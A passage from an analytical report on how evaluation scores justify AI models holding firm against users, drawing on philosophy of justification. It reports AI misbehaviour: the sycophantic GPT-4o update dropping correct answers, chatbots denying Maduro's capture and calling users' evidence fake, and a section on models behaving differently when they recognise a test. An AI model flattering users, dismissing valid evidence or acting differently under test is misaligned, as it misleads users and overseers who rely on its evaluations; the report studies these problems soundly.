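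Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release in future.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the trial with users partly by the same kind of rating. If people tend to give agreement a thumbs-up, a model that has become too agreeable will do well in such a trial because of that flaw. The prepared questions didn't have this problem, but they weren't designed to detect sycophancy.

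OpenAI gives no figure for how often the updated model abandoned correct answers, so we can't use the episode to estimate how wrong a score like the 95% on drug interactions might be. But it shows that a model can pass a broad set of tests while one important kind of behaviour gets worse. A high pharmacology score would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model would keep its warning when a user disliked it.

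Even a test designed to detect sycophancy may miss some forms of it. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that existing tests concentrate on agreement, changed answers and factual errors, and so overlook praise, framing and omission. They propose to count a response as sycophantic if the user gives some cue, the model moves towards it, and the response becomes less truthful, critical or complete as a result. They have tried this rule on only 48 examples so far, but it identifies a real gap in the tests of firmness. After a user objects, a model could keep its warning about simvastatin but stop mentioning muscle damage. A test that recorded only whether the model still said "don't take them together" would count that as holding firm.

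### Longer conversations

Many tests contain one question, or one question and one objection, but real users may keep objecting. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of giving up a correct answer at each objection, regardless of what happened before, and never returns to an answer it has given up. It would keep 95% of its correct answers after one objection, 77% after five, and 60% after ten. A test with a single objection would measure the first figure accurately, but developers could learn little from it about how the model responds to a persistent user.

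A real model's chance of giving in probably changes as the conversation goes on. It might rise steadily, or it might fall because the model finds the same objection less persuasive the fourth time. Developers can learn which only by running longer tests or studying real conversations. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context". No prepared set of conversations could cover that whole range, though a random sample of real ones might come close if users agreed to it.

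The way testers write their prompts also affects the scores. Botas and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, write the prompts for the Pander Score, their measure of deference to users. In conversation, every model they tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts by GPT-5.4-mini. The scores of the leading developers' main models ranged from about zero to 28, so changing which model wrote the prompts could affect a score almost as much as changing which model was tested. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A company could therefore use such a test with some confidence to choose between two models, but a model's score would not give it a reliable estimate of how much it defers to its own users.

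### Tests that a model can recognise

So far this report has assumed that the model behaves the same way during tests as at other times. Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can happen when that assumption is wrong. In 2015 the company admitted installing software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. The measurements were accurate, but they didn't reflect what the cars emitted on the road.

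A language model could acquire a similar habit without anyone intending it. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, with a clear right answer and no spelling mistakes, and the model's training data may include many published tests. If developers reward firmness mainly in dialogues that look like tests, the model may learn to be firm in those but still give in when a tired parent writes in fragments. Its accuracy on each type of question would then differ between tests and real use, and the bound would not apply no matter how well the developers matched the mix of question types.

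Some evidence suggests that the audience matters less than one might fear. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, models deferred to users about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer. But that experiment changed only the prompt's description of the audience. A model might ignore that description and still respond to subtler signs of a test, so developers should compare its test results with its behaviour in a sample of real disputes.

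### Questions with the wrong answer key

A test's answer key can also be wrong. Suppose that a model answers 950 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and that the key is wrong for 40 of them. If the errors in the key are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model will on average lose credit for 38 correct answers and gain credit for 2 wrong ones. Its score falls to 91.4%, which is close to its true accuracy of 95%. But of the 86 answers marked wrong, 38 are correct. Developers who trained the model to change those 86 answers would be teaching it errors almost half the time.

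The result is worse if the model and the key share their mistakes, which can happen when both rely on the same out-of-print handbook or popular website. If the model makes all 40 of the key's mistakes, it scores 99%. A user who disputes one of those 40 answers is right, but the model's especially high score appears to justify holding firm. Examiners can have specialists check the questions on which good models disagree with the key, but this misses any mistakes that the models share. To find those, someone has to check questions that the models apparently got right.

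### Who does the testing

Developers benefit from good results, and this can distort their evidence even if nobody lies. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 93% and its developers give it 20 tests of 200 questions each. By chance alone, its best score will typically be about 96%. If the developers publish only that score, the result is real but overstates the model's accuracy. Developers may also stop looking for faulty questions once the score is high, or drop a test as unfair when their model scores badly on it.

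A test is even weaker if it could never have produced a bad result. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. She repeatedly notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, though the gauge is her only evidence about the tank, and concludes that the gauge is generally reliable. Some philosophers explain her mistake by saying that she ran a "no-lose investigation", one that could not have counted against the gauge. Developers would be in much the same position if they let a model write the answer key for its own test.

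OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update could have produced evidence against it, since users could have disliked it. But the company wanted users to like its product, and their approval persuaded it to release the update even though some of its expert testers had sensed that something was off. To its credit, OpenAI published an unflattering account soon afterwards, though outsiders still have to take its word for what the tests contained.

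Outside evaluators have less reason to favour one developer, and they can give competing models the same test. Botas and colleagues are from the research organisations Sophron Research and Transluce. Their method needs no access to a model's internal workings, so they could test 18 models from eight developers. They were not fully independent of those developers, since models made by OpenAI and Google wrote the prompts and judged the responses. Using an Anthropic model as the judge instead made some differences between models less certain but reversed no clear ranking.

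Outsiders usually know less than developers about what users ask. Botas and colleagues used prompts written by models instead of real conversations. They also discarded cases in which the two judges' probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points. The judges agreed more closely than that on 88.5% of responses. Discarding the rest is reasonable for measurement, but ambiguous replies may be the ones that leave a user unsure whether to take two drugs together. It would be better for developers to supply a random sample of real disputes, with users' consent, and let outsiders decide how to mark them.

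### When a mismatch removes the warrant

Suppose the developers' test contained very few hard questions, the model is poor at them, and a user disputes its answer to one. The four positions differ on whether the model lacked warrant all along or lost it only when somebody noticed the problem or should have.

On the extension of Goldberg's view, the test results never warranted the answer, so a mismatch does not by itself make it unwarranted. The answer is warranted if the process behind it is reliable on such questions, however bad the test was. Otherwise it was unwarranted from the start, even if nobody could have known. This view is simple, but the result depends on which class of questions we use to measure reliability. Measured over all drug interactions, the process is 93.2% reliable, and even the answers to hard questions seem warranted.

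Some reliabilists would instead measure reliability under normal conditions. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) discusses accounts on which normal conditions for a process are those in which it can fulfil its function. A car's fuel gauge has the function of indicating the fuel level because someone designed it to. If models get their functions in the same way, a model that is reliable in the conversations it was made for could give a warranted warning in one that its developers didn't plan for, even if it is unreliable in conversations of that kind. This seems too generous when unplanned conversations are common. If a third of users write in a language that the developers ignored, it is odd to excuse the model's errors in that language by calling the conditions abnormal.

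Reliabilists also need to explain how a belief can lose its justification. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice sees a red vase and believes that it is red. Then a friend tells her that it is a white vase under a red light. Goldman suggested in 1979 that Alice is no longer justified, because she could have relied on another reliable process, believing her friend, which would have led her to give up her belief. Critics have found counterexamples to this rule, but it suggests how a test that nobody ran could matter. If the developers could easily have tested the model on the hard questions, and the results would have led them to stop trusting its answers, perhaps the neglected test is a defeater.

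If someone should have had evidence against her belief but didn't, philosophers call that evidence a normative defeater. A doctor who leaves a drug-safety notice unopened on her desk may be unjustified in prescribing the drug, even though she knows nothing against it. It is less clear that the developers' failure to run a test they should have run counts against the model. Goldberg's extended process includes thinking that helped to form the belief, and a test that nobody ran didn't help to form it. To count the missing test, one would have to add that justification depends on what everyone in the process should have done, as well as on what they did.

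If the developers' reasons can directly justify the model in holding firm, the mismatch matters when it affects those reasons. Suppose the developers carefully matched their test to the questions they expected, but a new group of users asked different ones. The developers were justified in trusting the score, and their justification might still extend to the model until the first complaints arrived. But if they left out the hard questions because they didn't want to see the results, their confidence was never justified, so no justification could extend to the model. OpenAI's position in 2025 fell between these cases. It had good results and no sycophancy test, although its own staff had already given it a reason to want one.

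The difference between a mistake that someone should have prevented and one that nobody could have prevented matters most on the instrument view. On Goldberg's account of thermometers, a user loses justification if the error reflects the makers' failure to do what he was entitled to expect of them. A user may reasonably expect a company to test its model on common questions, but probably not on every rare combination of drugs. Whether the developers noticed a gap in their test therefore matters less than whether they should have. If the model holds firm and is wrong, the user was justified in relying on it only if careful testing would probably have missed that kind of mistake.

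Someone who requires access would look at what the model can tell during the dispute. If its instructions describe the test as mostly easy questions, and it can see that this one is hard, it immediately loses its reason to hold firm, even if the developers haven't thought of the problem. If its instructions give only the score, it can't see the mismatch, so it has a misleading reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a misleading reason provides justification.

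Beddor considers a similar disagreement about a woman deceived by the evil demon. Some reliabilists hold that she is blameless but not justified. He doubts that this is enough, because she still seems, in some sense, to believe as she should. One could say the same of a model that has only the score. But unlike the demon's victim, who has no way to discover her situation, the model could ask the user whether the patient is a child, very old, or taking anything else. If it holds firm without asking, it has ignored evidence it could easily have obtained.

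## When the evaluations are out of date

An evaluation that matches users' conversations today may not match them next year. The simvastatin model's developers tested it in April and a user disputed its answer in May, so little could have changed. But companies often offer a model for a year or more, and they keep adjusting it.

A score can go out of date because the world changes, because the developers change the model, its instructions or its tools, or because people start using it differently. Changes in the world are the easiest to overlook, since they can make a model's answers wrong even if nobody changes the model.

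### Denying the news

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from text that its developers collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The model gets information about later events only if a user mentions them, the developers add them to its instructions, or the model looks them up.

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of four AI services why the United States had done this. According to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up-to-date answers. ChatGPT replied that this hadn't happened and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected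 the premise of the question. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that when some users offered screenshots of the news as proof, the chatbots dismissed them as fakes or rumours.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Gemini 3 in 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* recounts that the model insisted he had fabricated them to trick it. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

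In these disputes, the models held firm against users who were right, some of whom had given good evidence. Claude also began with old information in WIRED's test, but it treated the age of that information as a reason to check. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first wrote that the capture had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, then searched for recent developments and summarised what it found.

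These are single incidents, so they don't show how often models deny real events. They also don't show that models should believe whatever users tell them about the news. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated the misinformation, before and after Full Fact had written about it. A model that accepted every screenshot would make more of these mistakes.

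### "I would have heard by now"

People often reject a rumour because they would have heard if it were true. Suppose someone tells a woman that the prime minister resigned yesterday morning. She has seen nothing about it, so she concludes that it didn't happen. In *Relying on Others*, Goldberg treats her reasoning as an inference from two premises, that she would have heard by now if it had happened and that she doesn't remember hearing about it.

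Nobody has told her that the prime minister is still in office, so her belief doesn't rest on testimony in the ordinary way. But she still relies on other people, because her first premise is true only if journalists and others in her community find out about such events and report them. Goldberg calls this coverage reliability. He treats the journalists' institutions as background conditions for the process that forms her belief, and doesn't include the journalists' thinking in that process. A reliabilist has to consider those conditions when assessing whether she is justified.

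Goldberg was writing about people, but the denials of Maduro's capture look like the same inference, whatever produced them. The first premise is false for anything that happened after the cutoff of a model without a source of news. Reporters may cover an event thoroughly without their work reaching the model, so the model's lack of information about Maduro's capture was no evidence that he was still free. A researcher returning from six months at a polar station without a radio would make the same mistake if she denied that an election had taken place because she hadn't heard about it.

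Unlike the researcher, who knows how long she was away, a model may not know today's date and may be wrong about its own cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoffs are unreliable and that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months beyond them. In coverage of the Venezuelan case, Levante-EMV reported a cutoff of June 2024 for GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, while Rzeczpospolita reported 31 August 2025. The release date is a safer guide, since developers rarely change a released model's weights, though they may add news to its system prompt. Coverage is probably thinner for events closer to the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years and the training texts include only what they had written by then.

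A model that can search the web can reason that it would find a report of an event if the event had happened. This is a good reason to reject a claim only if the model has actually searched. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that companies don't run a search for every question because searches are slow and expensive. Automated systems decide when to search, and companies don't disclose how those decisions are made. When researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism put WIRED's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They doubt that OpenAI had retrained the model in two days, so they attribute the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

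The critic Gary Marcus offers another explanation in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. He tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about WIRED's results, found that it no longer made the mistake, and inferred that people at OpenAI had patched it. Neither explanation requires any change in what the model had learned, so an evaluation of the model without its search tool would have been a poor guide to what users saw on either day.

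A search may also miss recent news. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* describes an informal test run after several companies released new models in September 2026. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all correctly named the winner of that summer's World Cup, but Claude still named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones, even with search enabled. Answers can also depend on the language of the question. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked Gemini whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran. Gemini referred to the 2026 war and to American casualties when asked in English, but discussed only what might happen in a future conflict when asked in Persian.

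### How quickly a score loses its value

Some facts change much faster than others. In a hypothetical set of yes/no facts, such as whether a health service will pay for particular drugs, 5% change each year. A model answers 96% of questions about them correctly when its training data end. This example assumes that the model can't look anything up and that no fact changes twice.

After 18 months, the share of facts that haven't changed is 0.95^1.5, or about 92.6%. On the other 7.4%, the model's right answers have become wrong and its wrong answers have become right. Its accuracy is now

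0.96 × 0.926 + 0.04 × 0.074 ≈ 0.89

A loss of seven points matters a great deal in a dispute with a well-informed user. Suppose the user keeps up with the changes and stays right 95% of the time. By the earlier formula for yes/no disagreements, the model's chance of being right when they disagree starts at about 0.56. It falls below one half after two and a half months, when the model becomes less accurate than the user, and is 0.30 after 18 months.

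Almost all of this decline comes from the facts that have changed. Out of 10,000 questions, about 740 now have a different answer. The model and the user disagree on about 676 of these, and the user is nearly always right. They also disagree on about 796 of the other 9,260, and in those disagreements the model is right 56% of the time, as it was at the start. So when this user objects to an answer, the chance that the fact has changed rises from 7.4% to about 46%. The objection is therefore a good reason to check for recent changes, even if the user gives no argument.

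The result is very different if the user is as out of date as the model. Suppose he learned the facts when the model did, was right about 95% of them, and hasn't checked since. He and the model now make the same mistake about most of the changed facts, so they don't disagree about those. When they do disagree, the model is right about 55% of the time, almost as often as at the start. An old score is therefore most misleading in disputes with people who have newer information.

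Arithmetic doesn't change. If the model's 96% came from a test of multiplication, its chance of being right when it disagreed with the same user would still be 0.56 after 18 months or ten years, as long as nobody altered the model. Pharmacology is somewhere in between. Clarithromycin will keep slowing the breakdown of simvastatin, but regulators approve new drugs and revise recommended doses. If only 0.5% of the facts changed each year, the model in the example would stay more accurate than the user for over two years. A single expiry date for a whole evaluation would be too late for some subjects and too early for others, so it would be better to give each subject its own.

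### Changing the model or its uses

Developers may improve a model's tone and expect its answers to stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this expectation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving the meaning. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten responses.

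The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by about 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical exam questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief to the question, as someone disputing a correct answer does. To check whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on terse, neutral versions of the same responses. Those models did about as well as the originals or better.

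Repeating only the usual tests would probably not have revealed the problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on a broad exam of general knowledge, and all five did about as well on school mathematics. Developers who change a model's manner should therefore repeat the tests on the subjects they care about, including tests in which a user objects.

The models in this experiment are now old, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better ways to make a model friendly. Their results still give developers a reason not to assume that a change of tone is harmless. If the simvastatin model's accuracy on drug interactions fell by 8.6 points, from 95% to 86.4%, its chance of being right in a dispute with a user who is right 70% of the time would fall from 89% to 73%. Yet if its instructions still included the April score, it would keep citing an earlier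 version's result.

Even a change to the instructions can affect a model's accuracy. When the researchers used a system prompt to ask three of the models for warmth, without changing the weights, the effects were weaker and less consistent, but one model's accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but marking a thousand answers about drugs takes much longer.

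A score can become misleading when a model's use changes, even if the model would still get the same marks. Suppose the company first sells the simvastatin model to hospitals and a year later puts it in an app for patients. The April test may have matched what doctors asked, but patients ask different questions and leave out details that a doctor would mention. People may also ask a model harder questions once it has handled easy ones well.

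Users' own accuracy can change too. If they start checking a second chat assistant before they object, they may be right 95% of the time instead of 70%. Assuming the two assistants make mistakes independently, the first model's chance of being right in a dispute would fall from 89% to 50%. The model would still be as accurate as its tests showed, but the developers' estimate of users' accuracy would be out of date.

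### Who should have checked

Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually treat this as a Gettier case, since the man's belief is justified but true only by luck. In the example of changing facts, about 30 of the model's 10,000 answers are like this. They were wrong when the model's training data ended, but the facts have since changed to match them.

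In a note to *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg suggests that the man may not be justified after all. If people are entitled to expect somebody to check clocks for stoppages, the clock is unreliable because somebody failed to meet that expectation, and this defeats the man's justification. The example is a Gettier case only if there was no such expectation. Goldberg accepts that some philosophers will dislike having fewer Gettier cases, and he leaves the difficult details for later work.

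Whether users can fairly expect a chat assistant to be maintained depends partly on what its makers have told them. WIRED called the chatbots' denials "expected behavior" because the models had knowledge cutoffs. CJR objects that this makes users responsible for anticipating failures they can't see or control. It argues that a product advertised as having live search is defective if it doesn't search when asked about current events. This seems right for services that promise current answers. Users can expect less from a company that sells a model without search and clearly states its cutoff.

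Laboratories have a more settled practice of having their instruments recalibrated at regular intervals, and again after a repair or a hard knock. Many lengthen the interval if an instrument has stayed accurate and shorten it if the instrument has drifted. Developers could schedule retests the same way for each subject they test. But unlike a laboratory balance, which drifts because the instrument itself changes, an unaltered model can become wrong because the facts change. Inspecting the model for changes would not reveal this, so somebody has to compare its answers with current facts.

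As published in July 2025, the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains something like a recalibration schedule. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report on how they assess severe risks from their most advanced models, such as help with making biological weapons. They must update a report when they have reasonable grounds to think that it no longer justifies accepting those risks. Such grounds include further training, new tools, changed uses and findings that cast doubt on the original evaluations. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but generally not if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged.

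These duties concern severe risks, so an outdated answer about a drug would not normally trigger them. The exemption for unchanged models would also be a mistake in a rule about factual accuracy, because a model's knowledge goes out of date when the model is left unchanged. Still, if companies regularly update their safety reports under the Code, users may reasonably come to expect similar care with ordinary answers.

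If developers should have repeated a test and didn't, the missing result may be a normative defeater. Philosophers disagree about what kind of "should" this is. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion discusses Goldberg's view that it comes from social expectations and Feldman's view that it is moral. She argues that the social view lets bad social norms influence what it is proper to believe. She thinks the moral view conflicts with widely accepted conditions on what people must be in a position to know to deserve blame.

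Simion's book is about people, but her objection to the social view is a serious one for AI. If no company repeated its tests, and users learned to expect nothing better, the social standard might not require anyone to have the missing results. The whole industry could then avoid defeaters by being equally careless. Goldberg could reply that people may be entitled to expect more than companies usually do, but he would have to explain what entitles them to it.

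On Simion's own account, people have an obligation to take up evidence that is easily available to them. Evidence here means facts that they are in a position to know and that make a claim more probable, and ignoring it is a kind of malfunction. If this extends to models, Gemini 3 malfunctioned when it dismissed Karpathy's articles, because the evidence was in the conversation. ChatGPT arguably did too, because it only had to search. A model with no search tool, talking to a user who gives no reason, has no such evidence to ignore. The account's implications are less clear when developers could easily have repeated a test but didn't, because there is no new result for anyone to know.

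Simion's approach helps divide responsibility between a model and its developers. If a company makes its model friendlier and never repeats the drug test, the company is at fault, because nothing in a conversation would reveal the problem to the model. If the model has today's date, its cutoff and a working search tool, and still insists that an event last week didn't happen, its own response is also at fault. The two faults are hard to separate in the Venezuelan case, because the system that failed to start a search was part of the product OpenAI designed. Someone who treats the model as an instrument would hold the developers responsible for both faults.

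### Reliable models with expired tests

A model may still be reliable on the disputed question even when its developers' evaluation results are too old to give them good reason to trust it there. A model can also become unreliable soon after it was evaluated. For example, developers may have excellent results from last week about a model that became unreliable yesterday, when a regulator changed the rules.

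The table shows whether, under each position, the model may hold firm against a bare objection. For the instrument view, it shows whether the user may rely on the model's answer. The table assumes that the developers' reasons can reach the model and that the model can see the test results and their date.

| | Extension of Goldberg's view | Developers' reasons | Instrument | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
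| Reliable, current evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable, expired evidence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unreliable, current evidence | No | Yes | Yes, if careful testing would have missed the fault | Yes, though the evidence is misleading |
| Unreliable, expired evidence | No | No | Only if users could not expect a new test | No |

The positions disagree most clearly about a reliable model whose tests are out of date. Suppose that in June the developers rewrite the simvastatin model's instructions to make it friendlier, but don't repeat the drug test. By luck, the model stays just as reliable. In July a user disputes its warning about clarithromycin. A reliabilist would say that the model's answer is as well warranted as it was in May, because the process behind it is just as likely to produce a true answer. Someone who requires evidence would say that the model earned its April score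 under different instructions, and that nobody now has good reason to think the score still applies.

Under Goldman's rule, applied earlier to the questions that developers hadn't tested, the failure to repeat the test doesn't defeat the model's warrant. A neglected test matters under that rule only if its result would have led the developers to stop trusting the model, and here the model would have scored about 95% again. Goldberg's remark about the stopped clock doesn't apply either, because this model, unlike the clock, is reliable. The developers may have been careless, but their carelessness hasn't produced any evidence against the answer. However, the model lacks a reason in its favour from outside the dispute.

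As with the disputes about simvastatin and the cat, nobody involved can act on the difference. Another company could have made the same change with worse luck, and neither the developers nor the model could tell which situation they were in until somebody ran a test. A reliabilist can still call the answer justified, but that doesn't help the developers decide what the model should do in July.

The developers could repeat the test. If the model scored 95% again, anyone who requires evidence could accept that the model is justified in holding firm, provided they also accept how the result reaches the model. For a reliabilist, the new score would show only that the company had been lucky in June.
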